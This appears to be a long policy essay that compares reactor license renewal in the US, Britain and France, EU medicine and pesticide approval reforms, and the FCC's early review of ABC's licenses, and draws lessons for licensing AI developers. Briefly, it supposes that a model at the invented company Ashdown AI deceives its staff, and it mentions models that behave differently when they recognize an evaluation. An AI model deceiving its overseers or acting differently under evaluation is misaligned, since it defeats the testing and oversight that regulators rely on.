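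The NRC follows essentially the same process for second renewals, which extend a plant's licensed operation from 60 to 80 years, with extra guidance on older parts, according to its *Backgrounder on Subsequent License Renewal*.

In a separate environmental review, the NRC considers whether another 20 years of operation would damage the environment too much to be allowed. To avoid studying the same questions at every plant, it relies on a generic study of matters such as groundwater and the effect of cooling systems on fish. It then writes a supplement for each plant and invites public comments on a draft. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld this use of a generic analysis for severe accidents, as Patel (2026) reported in *Federal Court Upholds NRC's Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*.

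People whom a renewal might harm can ask for a hearing before a licensing board. They can normally argue only that the owner has failed to deal with aging or that the NRC has not met its environmental rules. Under the 1991 rule, the board could hear another safety issue only if the Commission itself agreed. The challenger had to offer initial evidence that the problem would occur only in the added years and that the public would not be adequately protected unless the NRC resolved it. These limits are narrower than those in the case of the television station WLBT, whose opponents could attack its whole record.

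### What the review leaves out

Many commenters on the 1991 rule thought it excluded too much from review. Some argued that the current licensing basis of certain plants was already inadequate, citing unreliable valve testing, flooding through floor drains and the danger of hydrogen explosions. They also objected to exemptions and to grandfather clauses, which excuse older plants from newer rules.

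Public interest groups were particularly concerned about emergency plans. Over several decades a town can grow up around a plant, and its roads may no longer be adequate to evacuate everyone in time. But the renewal review excludes traffic and population because they affect an evacuation today as well as one in 20 years. It excludes a new chemical plant next door, or a river that floods more often than the designers expected, for the same reason.

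The NRC replied that it already reviewed these matters continuously. Each owner had to have its emergency plan reviewed every year by people not responsible for carrying it out. Each owner also had to hold a yearly exercise, and the exercises had to cover all 16 of the NRC's planning standards within five years. The NRC also pointed out that its own inspections and oversight had identified every one of the technical problems.

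The reply about emergency plans is fairly strong, since exercises happen every year, much more often than renewals. The reply about technical problems is weaker, because a list of problems the NRC found cannot show how many it missed.

An earlier program suggests that a broader review, covering an entire plant, can find weaknesses that routine supervision has left uncorrected. In 1977 the NRC began to re-examine the designs of 10 of the oldest operating plants, covering about 90 topics. The plants generally needed corrective action on 27 of those topics. In 1991, 22 of the 27 were still open, although the NRC had decided that none required immediate action to protect the public. Like British and French regulators, who review plants every ten years, the NRC did not wait for a license to expire before starting the program.

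Extending a plant's life can also change which safety improvements are worth paying for. An upgrade that costs too much for a plant with 10 years left may be worthwhile if the plant will run for 30. The NRC checked for this before it adopted the rule. Of the 249 general safety issues it had resolved by October 1990, 139 had led to no new requirements for existing plants. For three of those, it found that another 20 years of operation might change the decision. It confirmed its original decision on two and was already reconsidering the third.

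That result supports the NRC's view that reopening everything at renewal would have changed little. But the agency was checking its own past decisions, and for the industry as a whole instead of plant by plant.

Between renewals, the backfit rule generally lets the NRC impose a new requirement on an existing plant only if it would substantially improve safety and its benefits justify its cost. The NRC can disregard cost when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to make the plant comply with existing requirements.

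A broader renewal review could have let the NRC ask for improvements that it would struggle to justify at other times. This helps explain why utilities wanted the 1991 rule to accept the current licensing basis without reservation, and why critics wanted that basis reopened.

### The record so far

By January 2022 the NRC had renewed the licenses of 94 commercial reactors. Fifty-eight of them had run past their original 40-year terms, and eight of those had since closed. Another reactor with a renewed license had closed before reaching 40 years. The NRC's account of the program lists no refusals.

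Second renewals now allow 25 reactors at 13 plants, more than a quarter of the American fleet, to operate for 80 years, according to Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses* (2026). The NRC approved 16 of these renewals in the 18 months to June 2026. Reviews stalled in 2022, when the Commission decided that its generic environmental study did not cover second renewals, and restarted in 2024.

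The NRC has also become faster at reviewing renewal applications. It first aimed to finish a review within 22 months, and later within 18. The Hatch plant in Georgia received its second renewal in June 2026, just under 13 months after its owner applied. An NRC official said in Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) that the agency now aims for one year, provided the application is good and the owner communicates well.

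As with broadcasters, the lack of refusals is hard to interpret. Owners are unlikely to pay to apply for a plant they cannot repair at a reasonable cost. NRC staff meet applicants beforehand and ask for more information during the review, so an owner has many chances to fix a weak application. A review can also improve safety without ending in refusal, because the owner may have to promise new inspections to get its license renewed.

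It also shows little about how carefully the staff checked the applications. In 2007 the NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, audited the renewal program and considered the process comprehensive, but found passages in the staff's safety reports that repeated the owners' applications almost word for word. The reports often failed to show what the reviewers had verified for themselves. The reviewers may have checked the applications carefully, but no one else could confirm it from the reports. An AI regulator that copied a developer's safety case into its own findings would create the same problem.

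### What the 2026 proposals would change

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider how long renewed licenses last and to extend them as appropriate. The agency responded on July 1, 2026, with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would double the longest renewal term but keep the safety review focused on aging.

| | Rule in force | 2026 proposal |
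|---|---|---|
| Longest renewal | 20 years | 40 years |
| Earliest application | 20 years before the license expires | Any time during the current operating period |
| Start of the renewed license | Immediately, replacing the old license | When the old license expires |
| Parts in the aging review | All passive, long-lived parts in scope | The same, or a selection based on risk that the owner proposes and justifies |
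| Early site permit | Up to 20 years, renewable | No end date, but time-sensitive findings stay settled for only 20 years |

The start date is later because the Atomic Energy Act limits a license to 40 years. At present, an owner can apply only when its license has 20 years or less left, so adding 20 more never produces a license longer than 40 years. Adding 40 years to a license with 15 years left would produce a 55-year license, so the NRC would instead issue a second license that begins when the first one ends.

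A plant now in its first renewal term could eventually run for 100 years, and one in its second could reach 120. Existing guidance on aging covers only the first 80 years, so owners who wanted to run a plant longer would have to address the gaps themselves until the NRC updated it.

In 1991, the NRC said it might lift the 20-year limit once it had enough confidence in owners' programs for managing aging, and it now has that confidence. Most American reactors have operated for more than 40 years, and the NRC says its inspections have confirmed that owners find and fix aging problems in time. It reports no fundamental gaps in the understanding of aging that owners could not address.

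The drawback is that the NRC would lose a scheduled chance to find its own mistakes. Owners could also apply much earlier, so the NRC might in principle approve aging-management programs in a plant's tenth year that would have to work until its eightieth. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring owners to update the renewed license before it takes effect. The NRC could also still impose new requirements if a problem emerged.

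The NRC is more cautious about which parts to review. Owners could not drop passive parts from the review just because they had been reliable. The NRC warns that new kinds of damage may appear, or known kinds may progress faster than expected. Richard Feynman made a similar point about the space shuttle's earlier flights.

The proposal for early site permits may be the most useful one for AI. Such a permit approves a location before a company applies to build a reactor there. Under the proposal, the permit would no longer expire, but the NRC's conclusions about earthquakes, weather, neighboring industry and population would remain settled for only 20 years. After that, the holder would have to update the evidence before relying on it. An AI law could likewise give a developer a license with no end date but bar the developer from relying on safety tests older than a certain age.

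The NRC accepts that facts about a site go out of date within about 20 years, yet a renewal review does not normally reopen the safety findings based on those facts. This may still be defensible, because the NRC supervises an operating plant continuously and can order changes when conditions around it change.

None of this was law by late October 2026. On October 22, the NRC finalized a different rule, which it called the first major change to reactor regulations completed under Trump's order, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Nuclear News reported in August that the final version of the larger rule would probably come in December. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the Commission might review it around the end of the year or early in 2027.

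The environmental half of the review may shrink too. A separate proposal would let the NRC make more decisions, including some connected with renewals, without a detailed environmental study, according to *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal* (Patel, 2026).

### One aging machine and many new models

The NRC's argument about timing applies well to AI. When a model deceived the staff of the invented company Ashdown AI in May 2028, the danger was immediate, so a regulator should have investigated at once, even though Ashdown's renewal application was not due until September. A public list of Ashdown's commitments, kept up to date like a reactor's licensing basis, would also help the regulator check whether the company was meeting them.

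The NRC can leave much out of a renewal review only because it supervises plants closely between renewals. It stations inspectors at the plants, reviews reports of unusual events every day, and can compare a new problem with decades of experience at similar reactors. A new AI regulator would have none of this at first. If it assumed from the start that its everyday supervision was adequate, it could fail to examine the most serious risks either during the license term or at renewal.

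The larger difference is what the regulator examines. A reactor vessel stays in place for the life of the plant, so engineers can still use a steel sample they tested 10 years ago to help predict how the same vessel will behave 10 years from now. An AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, do not corrode. Reviewers who checked only for deterioration would find almost nothing to examine in an unchanged model, even if criminals had since discovered new ways to misuse it.

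Ashdown also replaces its leading model every March and September. Under nuclear law, a large enough replacement requires more than a license renewal. When the owner of a research reactor wanted to replace its control rods, their drive mechanisms, and the instruments in its core and control room with completely different designs, NRC staff required a new construction permit.

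## How do regimes without expiry dates re-examine a licensee?

British and French reactor licenses have no end date, but every ten years the operator must complete a safety review that covers far more than an American license renewal does. These reviews can be as strict as any renewal because operators must measure old plants against modern standards. The European Union is dropping the five-year term for most new medicines and may drop fixed terms for many pesticides. These are harder tests of open-ended licensing, since nothing as thorough as the nuclear reviews would replace the lost renewals.

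### The British review

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every British nuclear site license, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. Condition 14 requires the operator to write safety cases, and Condition 15 requires it to review them periodically. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, in practice, the operator carries out a comprehensive study every ten years to justify continued operation.

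According to ONR's *LC 15*, a guide for the agency's inspectors, the operator has to check whether its safety case is still adequate, compare the case with current standards for new plant, evaluate any deficiencies, and make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable. ONR says the review should also cover the plant's physical condition, its operating experience, and its management and safety culture. It should look at least ten years ahead and, in less detail, to the end of the plant's life.

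The British review differs from the American one mainly in comparing old reactors with new ones. American reviewers check whether an aging reactor can keep meeting its existing requirements. Suppose a reactor built today would have its emergency generators in separate buildings, while an old one has both in a single room. American reviewers would normally leave that arrangement alone at renewal, but a British operator would have to identify the gap and decide what to do about it.

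British law requires the operator to make an improvement unless its cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The operator might therefore have to build a fire wall between the two generators, but not a second generator building. Under the American backfit rule, by contrast, the NRC generally has to justify a new requirement.

The operator also carries much of the burden of proof. If prosecutors charge a company with failing to do everything reasonably practicable for safety, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires the company to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. ONR therefore negotiates from a strong position during a review, even though the license will not end if ONR and the operator disagree.

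ONR can act on a poor review without revoking the license. It can direct the operator to reassess a particular hazard by a set date, or to shut down part of the plant. It can also require the operator to get ONR's consent before restarting a reactor after a periodic shutdown for inspection. If ONR does nothing, the reactor stays off. An open-ended license can therefore include points at which operation cannot continue without the regulator's approval, as when a fixed-term license expires.

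Hunterston B in Scotland and Hinkley Point B in Somerset, nuclear plants that started up in 1976, each went through a ten-yearly review near the end of their lives. Their reactor cores are made of graphite bricks, which crack with age and cannot be replaced. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ONR judged both reviews adequate. ONR also accepted a revised safety case for the graphite, with recommendations.

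ONR reviewed the plant as a whole on a ten-year cycle, but it set a much shorter limit on one Hunterston reactor because of cracks in the graphite. Despite that approval, the cracks kept the reactor shut from March 2018 until August 2020, when ONR allowed it to run for about six more months before the operator, EDF, needed a new permission. EDF closed both plants in 2022, a year ahead of schedule.

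### The French review of the 900-megawatt reactors

In France, the government authorizes a nuclear plant for an unlimited period after consulting the regulator. The operator then undergoes a periodic safety review every ten years, as ASN (2021) explained in a notice on the country's oldest reactors. ASN, the regulator at the time, became part of a larger agency, ASNR, in 2025.

In each French review, the operator checks whether the plant still complies with the rules that apply to it, including after years of wear. It also reassesses those rules in light of newer knowledge and newer reactors. The American renewal review resembles the compliance check, with a focus on aging, but has no real equivalent of the reassessment.

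The fourth review of EDF's 900-megawatt reactors was the most important so far. The 32 reactors began commercial operation between 1977 and 1988, and their designers had assumed a life of 40 years. Running them longer meant updating design studies or replacing equipment, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Because the reactors are so similar, ASN examined the questions they had in common before turning to each one:

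1. In January 2014 EDF submitted its plan for the review, which ASN cites in its final decision.
2. The public commented during a national consultation in 2018 and 2019. ASN consulted again on its draft decision in December 2020 and January 2021.
3. On February 23, 2021, ASN set the conditions on which all 32 reactors could operate for another ten years after their reviews.
4. EDF then takes each reactor out of service for a long inspection, carries out work on it and submits a report. After a public inquiry, the regulator decides on that reactor.
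5. EDF completes the remaining upgrades. The timetable from ASN for a single reactor runs until five years after the inspection.

ASN expected EDF to use the safety objectives for the newest generation of reactors as its benchmark, and expected the resulting upgrades to improve safety significantly. EDF mainly had to strengthen the reactors against hazards such as fires, floods and earthquakes, make the spent fuel pools safer, and prepare better for a meltdown. The meltdown preparations included adapting the space beneath the reactor so that molten fuel would spread out and cool before it could melt through the concrete base.

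EDF had to make the case for continued operation, and ASN tested it. EDF agreed to add to its technical file on most of the points ASN raised, and ASN imposed further requirements without first having to prove that any reactor was dangerous. ASN also required EDF to report publicly every year on its progress and on whether the company and its contractors had the capacity to finish on time, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator approves 50-year operation of 900 MWe reactors*.

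If EDF had failed to persuade ASN, the authorizations would have stayed in force until someone acted. The regulator can impose technical requirements and temporarily suspend a plant that poses a serious and imminent risk, but closing a plant permanently on safety grounds requires a government decree. France falls between the two kinds of open-ended license in the earlier table of terms and burdens, because the operator must justify itself on a fixed schedule but does not automatically lose its permission if the justification is unconvincing.

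The review has changed old plants more visibly than American renewals have. World Nuclear News' *Tricastin 1 cleared for ten more years* reports that one of the first reactors to finish the process can keep operating, with upgrades that ASN is applying reactor by reactor. The regulator has since extended the approach to the larger 1,300-megawatt reactors, whose fourth reviews will run until 2040. World Nuclear News' *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years* reports that EDF expects to spend €6 billion on extending their lives.

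The process is also slow. ASN issued its general decision seven years after EDF submitted its plan, and by then the oldest reactors had already passed 40 years. The French reactors kept running in the meantime, whereas an American owner would have needed a renewed license, or a renewal application filed on time, to keep operating. Ashdown AI, the invented company from earlier examples, would release 14 leading models in those seven years at a rate of two a year.

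ASN was also judging more than half of France's reactors at once, and refusing them all would have endangered the country's electricity supply. A regulator in that position has good reason to ask for upgrades instead of closures. An expiry date would not have removed that pressure. An AI regulator could face the same problem if hospitals, banks and government offices all relied on two or three developers.

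### Medicines lose their first renewal

Licensing of European medicines was already mostly open-ended. Under the old rule, an authorization lasted five years and the company then applied to renew it. Once renewed, it normally had no end date, although the regulator could require one more renewal if safety monitoring justified it (law firm Abreu Advogados, *New Rules on the Validity of Marketing Authorisations for Medicinal Products*, 2026).

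The new pharmaceutical laws will remove even that first renewal for most medicines. The European Parliament gave them final approval on November 25, 2026, and they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on December 3. They enter into force on December 23, but most provisions will not apply until December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The old five-year rule therefore still governs new medicines as of early December 2026.

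The European Medicines Agency says the change avoids "unnecessary administrative burden linked to renewals". That argument is fairly convincing because companies keep reporting on their medicines anyway. Under the standard schedule in existing law, a company sends regulators a safety report every six months for a medicine's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. The regulator has usually received six reports by the five-year renewal.

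A renewal mostly repackages evidence the regulator has already seen. It makes officials look at all the evidence together and decide whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, but they can do that at other times. In September 2010, for example, a safety review separate from renewal led EMA to recommend suspending the diabetes drug Avandia, which studies had linked to heart problems.

The Council of the EU's (2026) final compromise text of the directive keeps the five-year term in two cases. A national regulator can limit a new authorization to five years if it has objective safety reasons. The limit is automatic for a medicine authorized under exceptional circumstances, where the company cannot provide comprehensive data, for instance because too few people have the disease. In both cases the company must apply for renewal at least nine months before the end date, and a renewed authorization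 has no end date.

The regulator must also make an earlier check on any medicine with incomplete data, reassessing it within two years and then at intervals that depend on the risk. Existing law requires a reassessment every year, so the reform relaxes the schedule, but the regulator will still review these medicines most often.

That principle would suit AI well. A developer with strong evidence of safety could get an open-ended license, while one with inconclusive tests could get a short-term license and a list of studies to complete. European regulators already use such lists for medicines. They can require safety or effectiveness studies by set deadlines after a medicine goes on sale, as well as stricter reporting of side effects. An AI regulator could approve a model on condition that its developer test within six months whether the model behaves differently when it recognizes an evaluation.

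The burden of proof still shifts to the regulator once a medicine is on the market. Under the compromise text, regulators must refuse an application if the company has not sufficiently demonstrated the medicine's quality, safety or efficacy. The draft provision in the Council of the EU's *Comments from the delegations* (2025) lets them remove a medicine later only if they themselves conclude that it is harmful or ineffective, or that its risks outweigh its benefits. A medicine can therefore stay on the market despite inconclusive evidence that could have kept it from being approved.

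European medicines law also has an expiry rule based on disuse. At present an authorization lapses if the company does not sell the medicine within three years of getting it, or stops selling it for three years in a row. Abreu Advogados reports that the reform gives regulators more discretion over this rule. A similar provision could stop an AI developer from relying on outdated tests to release a model years after its approval.

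### Pesticides may lose theirs

The proposal for pesticides is more controversial and is not yet law. The EU approves a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest, and national governments then authorize the products that contain it. Approvals currently last 10 to 15 years before reassessment, according to *Food and Feed Safety Omnibus* by PAN Europe, a network that campaigns against hazardous pesticides.

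In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to make most substance approvals unlimited, mainly to reduce the workload of national authorities, which do most of the initial assessments. According to the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), these authorities miss the legal deadlines in most cases because they lack resources. They must keep renewing approvals for old substances before they expire, so new substances wait longer. Some applicants cannot find any country with time to assess a new product.

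The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists systematic renewals among the areas where authorities spend heavily "without corresponding improvements in safety outcomes". The Commission argued that this slows the replacement of older pesticides by safer ones, and pointed out that most approved substances have already been through at least one renewal.

Under the proposal, approvals would still expire for substances that the EU has marked for replacement because of their hazards, and for those that fail the normal criteria but that farmers need to fight a serious danger to plants. *European Commission confirms weakening of pesticide legislation* (Dupré and Kpenou, 2025) reports that the Commission also added an exception, missing from a leaked draft, for substances whose risk assessments contain uncertainties or data gaps. The Commission could order a full renewal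 or a narrower reassessment of any substance it selected, and would keep its existing power to review an approval at any time.

Even with the exceptions, 49 synthetic pesticides, including the weedkiller glyphosate, would gain unlimited approval if the proposal took effect on January 1, 2027. The count comes from the French campaign group Générations Futures, in PAN Europe's *Pesticide Action Network raises alarm over 49 pesticides facing unlimited approval* (2026).

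The proposal will not take effect that soon. In the spring, a compromise draft among member states capped first approvals at 15 years and reserved unlimited approval for low-risk substances, Agence Europe reported. National governments agreed on their negotiating position on September 30, 2026. PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) criticized that position for extending approval periods, and Moreau's *«La parole des scientifiques est bafouée»* (2026) reported that it would prolong many approvals by several years. Members of the European Parliament struggled to agree on their own compromise, according to Sandin's *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* (2026), and have postponed their vote until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026).

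### Would more staff clear the backlog?

Opponents say the Commission is abolishing renewals to solve a staffing problem. In September, 573 researchers, doctors and other experts asked the Parliament to pause its work until there was an independent assessment of the effects on health and the environment. Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026) reports that their letter cited the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which reviews the national assessments, as saying that a modest increase in its resources could significantly speed up work on the backlog.

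If a modest increase in EFSA's staff would be enough, workload is a weaker reason to abolish renewals. But national authorities write the first assessments, and an EFSA survey found that many of them lack the technical or scientific expertise to finish on time. If they remained short of staff, any experts EFSA added could be left waiting for drafts.

The strength of the Commission's workload argument for AI would depend on whether the regulator licensed developers or individual models. Europe has hundreds of pesticide substances to review, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could probably renew their licenses every two years without neglecting new applications. If it licensed each model separately, it would soon have many old models to renew, and the argument would be much stronger.

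### What expiry dates have removed

The best-known figures on withdrawals come from the EU's first review of older pesticides, which ended in 2009. About 1,000 active substances had been on the market in at least one member state before 1993. By the Commission's count, around 250 passed the review and about 70 failed it. The remaining 67 percent came off the market because companies submitted no evidence or incomplete evidence, or withdrew their applications.

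For every substance that regulators rejected, nearly ten left because no company made an adequate case for it. Requiring companies to make that case can therefore remove many products without the regulator proving anything against them. Nobody can tell from these figures how many of those products were dangerous, and some probably had too few buyers to justify the cost of new studies. This was a one-time review of substances that had never faced a common European test, so ordinary renewals would presumably remove a smaller share.

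Ordinary renewals have also revealed serious problems. During the renewal review of the insecticide chlorpyrifos, EFSA reported in August 2019 that it could not set a safe level of exposure. It was concerned about possible genetic damage and harm to children's developing brains. In January 2020, after farmers had used the substance for decades, the EU refused to renew its approval.

Regulators could have investigated chlorpyrifos earlier under their power to review any approval, but it was the renewal that obliged them to reach a decision. This is difficult to reconcile with the staff paper's claim that renewals add little to safety, which covered food and feed rules in general, not only pesticides.

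### Who has to start, and who has to prove

PAN Europe argues that unlimited approval would shift the burden of proof from industry to public authorities. European case law largely supports this. In 2013 the EU restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides to protect bees, years before their approvals were due to expire. The manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta sued. In 2018 the EU's General Court upheld the restrictions, but ruled that when the Commission reviews an approval early, it has to prove that the substance no longer meets the criteria.

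The court made that burden fairly light. The Commission only had to show that new science or new rules had undermined the earlier conclusion that the insecticides were acceptable, and did not have to prove that they were killing bees. On the same day, however, the court struck down most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of imposing them. A regulator that acts before an expiry date can therefore lose on procedure even when it has good scientific reasons.

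The Commission's proposal would keep one way of returning the burden to industry. If the Commission selected a substance for full renewal, the manufacturer would presumably have to submit and defend a new file. But the critics are right that approval would continue by default if an overworked or reluctant Commission left a substance off the list. In its *Food and feed safety simplification omnibus*, the EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee wants to reduce that risk by letting EFSA flag substances that need reassessment.

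Friends of the Earth Europe's *Food omnibus destroying pesticide safeguards to please industry* goes further and overstates the case by arguing that re-evaluations are the only times when companies must update their safety information. Companies must already notify regulators immediately if they learn that a product may be more harmful than expected, but they don't have to look for such evidence. A renewal can make a company repeat an old study with modern methods, which might reveal harms the company would otherwise never find.

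This is probably the main reason to treat the two reforms differently. A medicine's manufacturer must keep sending safety reports, and doctors can often connect a side effect to a particular drug. People rarely know which pesticides they have been exposed to, or how much, and harm may take decades to appear. A pesticide's renewal is one of the few occasions when somebody has to collect evidence of that harm.

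AI resembles medicines in some respects and pesticides in others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and report incidents quickly. It knows much less about a model that people have downloaded, and ordinary use may never reveal a capability that nobody has tried to exploit. A regulator that relied only on incident reports could discover either kind of problem too late to prevent harm.

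The table compares the European systems. The last column covers what happens when the regulator doubts the evidence.

| System | End date | Scheduled review | Benchmark | If the regulator is not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British reactors | None | Every ten years | Current standards for new plant, as far as reasonably practicable | ONR can order more work, withhold consent to restart or direct a shutdown |
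| French reactors | None | Every ten years | Existing rules and the objectives for newer reactors | Regulator can impose upgrades or suspend a plant that poses a serious and imminent risk |
| Medicines, old rule | Five years, then normally none | One renewal, plus regular safety reports | Balance of benefits and risks | Regulator can refuse renewal or require a second one |
| Medicines, new rule | None for most | Regular safety reports | Balance of benefits and risks | Regulator must conclude that the medicine is harmful or ineffective, or that its risks outweigh its benefits |
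| Pesticides, present rule | 10 to 15 years | Renewal | Current approval criteria | EU can refuse renewal |
| Pesticides, Commission proposal | None for many | None, unless the Commission selects the substance | Current approval criteria | Commission must show that the substance no longer meets the criteria, or order a full renewal |

### An open-ended license with a deadline inside it

Ashdown's open-ended license could borrow the strictest parts of the British system. It could require an annual safety review against the standards a new applicant must meet, and the regulator's consent before Ashdown releases a new leading model.

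In its 2028 review, Ashdown reports that its monitoring of models met the standard when it won the license but now falls short of the best methods available. It might have nothing to fix under an American-style review of existing commitments, but the British approach requires it to adopt the better methods unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If Ashdown has not persuaded the regulator by September 1, it must delay the new model.

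For new models, this arrangement would be stricter than a two-year license. Ashdown would have to persuade the regulator twice a year, and it could not release anything while the regulator was undecided. But its older models would stay on sale unless the regulator acted to remove them. That could suit hospitals and other customers who need continuity, but it would be a serious weakness if the older models were the dangerous ones.

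A legislature could close the gap by suspending Ashdown's permission to offer its older models whenever it missed a review or failed to satisfy the regulator. The license would still have no end date, but Ashdown would have to stop offering those models if the evidence was inconclusive, much as it would under an expiring license that put the burden of proof on the holder. Ashdown would still have the advantage of being able to resume under the same license once it had fixed the problem, instead of applying for a new one.

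## Can a renewal review be used to punish a licensee?

At a renewal review, a company has to justify itself to officials who can end its business, and those officials can use the review to threaten a company they dislike. In November 2026 a federal judge found that the FCC had probably done this to the television network ABC by ordering eight of its stations to apply for renewal years early.

### The order

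On April 27, 2026, President Trump told ABC to fire Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host who had joked about him and the first lady. The next day, the FCC ordered an early review of ABC's licenses, according to Bloomberg's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026).

The chief of the FCC's Video Division, not the commissioners, issued the *Order* (2026). It gave the stations 30 days to apply, under a rule that lets the agency demand an early application when it considers one essential to an investigation. The FCC was investigating whether the diversity programs of ABC's owner, Disney, discriminated. The order added that early renewal would show whether ABC had met its public interest obligations "more broadly".

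The discrimination investigation was already a year old. ABC and Disney's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the companies had handed over about 10,000 pages by April and had objected to requests about parts of Disney outside the FCC's authority. The FCC's court brief, *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026), calls Disney's answers deficient and says staff needed those wider records. But staff sent Disney their eleven-page explanation of the deficiencies only on May 15, more than two weeks after the order. The two sides had been in contact before then, but one might expect an agency that mainly wanted documents to send the explanation before issuing the order.

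The FCC's early-renewal order came 2.5 years before the license for ABC's station in Durham, North Carolina, was due to expire and 5.2 years before the one in Philadelphia was. Six of the eight licenses were less than halfway through their terms. According to the complaint, the FCC had not demanded an early renewal for more than half a century before that week, and it had never demanded early renewals from a group of network-owned stations at once.

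The stations applied on May 28, under protest. In its *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal* (2026), WABC in New York argued that the FCC could learn everything in its application in other ways. Opponents filed six petitions to deny the renewals. More than 150,000 people sent short comments, mostly in support of ABC, but the stations had run commercials asking viewers to write.

On July 16, ABC decided not to broadcast a prime-time address by Trump. During the address, he said the network should lose its licenses over the decision. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, later said the agency would consider the decision in the renewal review.

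### The ruling

Disney and ABC sued on August 18, claiming that the FCC was retaliating against them for speech protected by the First Amendment. On November 25, Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington refused to dismiss the case and granted a preliminary injunction, as Lindsay reported in *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order* (2026). The injunction stops the early review while the lawsuit continues. It is based on a finding that ABC will probably win, not a final judgment.

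The FCC argued that ABC had to show the review would not have happened without hostility to its speech, and that the real cause was Disney's lack of cooperation. Judge AliKhan found that ABC had met its burden on causation "at this stage" (Commander, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, 2026). She concluded that early renewal proceedings could "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" because a station could lose its license (Reason, *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses*, 2026).

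ABC had also asked AliKhan to forbid "any actions, formal or informal," that would pressure its editorial decisions. She refused because the network had not specified what threats it expected beyond the early renewals, Kunzelman and Bedayn reported in *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026). The ruling therefore does not stop the FCC from continuing its discrimination investigation.

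An FCC spokesperson called the decision in ABC's favor "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law". Chairman Carr said the agency would appeal (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

### Where the pressure came from

The power to call in a license early let the FCC choose which licensee to review and when. It also let the agency avoid a revocation case, where the burden of proof would have been on the agency, and instead put that burden on ABC years ahead of schedule. In its brief, the agency complained that an injunction would free the companies "from the burdens of proving their case in administrative proceedings".

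TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, told the FCC to bring an ordinary enforcement action if it had evidence that ABC's employment practices broke the rules. The group argued that if the agency wanted to enforce its view of the public interest, it should propose specific rules that people could challenge in court.

A vague renewal standard lets officials pressure licensees even when reviews happen on schedule. The law requires a station to have served the public interest, and Carr treated ABC's decision about the July address as relevant to that test. In March 2026, before the FCC had called in any of ABC's licenses, he used the ordinary expiry dates to threaten stations airing "fake news", warning that they could still "correct course before their license renewals come up".

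The standard also gives whoever runs the agency a lot of discretion. In January 2025, days before Carr became chairman, FCC staff dismissed three complaints about election coverage by ABC, CBS and NBC stations, along with a petition against a Fox station. Carr revived the three complaints but not the petition, although the law had not changed.

Waiting for a decision puts pressure on a licensee even if it expects to win. In October, ABC's lawyer compared its position to having its "head on a guillotine", according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review* (2026). ABC says it ordinarily would not have streamed the July address online, but did so after considering the risk of retaliation.

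The FCC called the effects on ABC's speech "minimal and self-inflicted" and pointed out that the stations could keep broadcasting throughout the review and any appeal. ABC defied the president by keeping his address off its main broadcast, so the pressure had limits. But a licensee that can keep operating still doesn't know which decisions officials will later hold against it. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, criticized the order in *FCC's Egregious Assault on the First Amendment Will Fail* (2026) and noted that taking away a license could require years of review. A review that long protects a station's license but also prolongs the uncertainty.

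### Punishment without an expiry date

An open-ended license would have given the FCC no renewal to bring forward, but it would not have protected ABC completely. Trump had repeatedly called for the FCC to revoke the network's licenses, which an agency can try to do under either kind of license. The discrimination investigation did not depend on an expiry date either. By August, ABC had answered more than 600 requests and produced over 13,000 pages. Gomez had predicted that one of the complaints Carr revived in January 2025 would stay open because "the process is the punishment", and it was still pending when Disney sued.

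The government can also investigate an organization that needs no license. In a case described in a D.C. Circuit order (2025), the Federal Trade Commission demanded records from Media Matters, a group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside antisemitic posts on X. Media Matters said the demand was retaliation, and a district court blocked it.

AI developers would be exposed in other ways too. A government that buys a developer's models could cancel its contracts or exclude it from new ones, whatever kind of license the developer held. Export controls restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 without any licensing law.

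An open-ended license only partly protects a company from political pressure, because officials can still investigate the company, cancel its contracts or revoke its license. But that partial protection is important. An investigation can be expensive, and a company can lose a major customer when a contract is canceled, but neither makes its whole business unlawful. Losing its license can, and a hostile official would normally need proof to revoke a license, while inconclusive evidence could be enough to refuse a renewal.

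An open-ended license loses much of this protection if it requires frequent approvals. If Ashdown AI, the invented company, needed the regulator's consent for every new model, a hostile official would have two chances a year to delay the company, instead of one every two years at renewal.

### Which safeguards would work for AI

A fixed calendar for renewal reviews would have prevented the early review of ABC. The rules would also need to set a minimum term, because an official who could not review a license early might instead keep renewing a disfavored company's license for only one year at a time.

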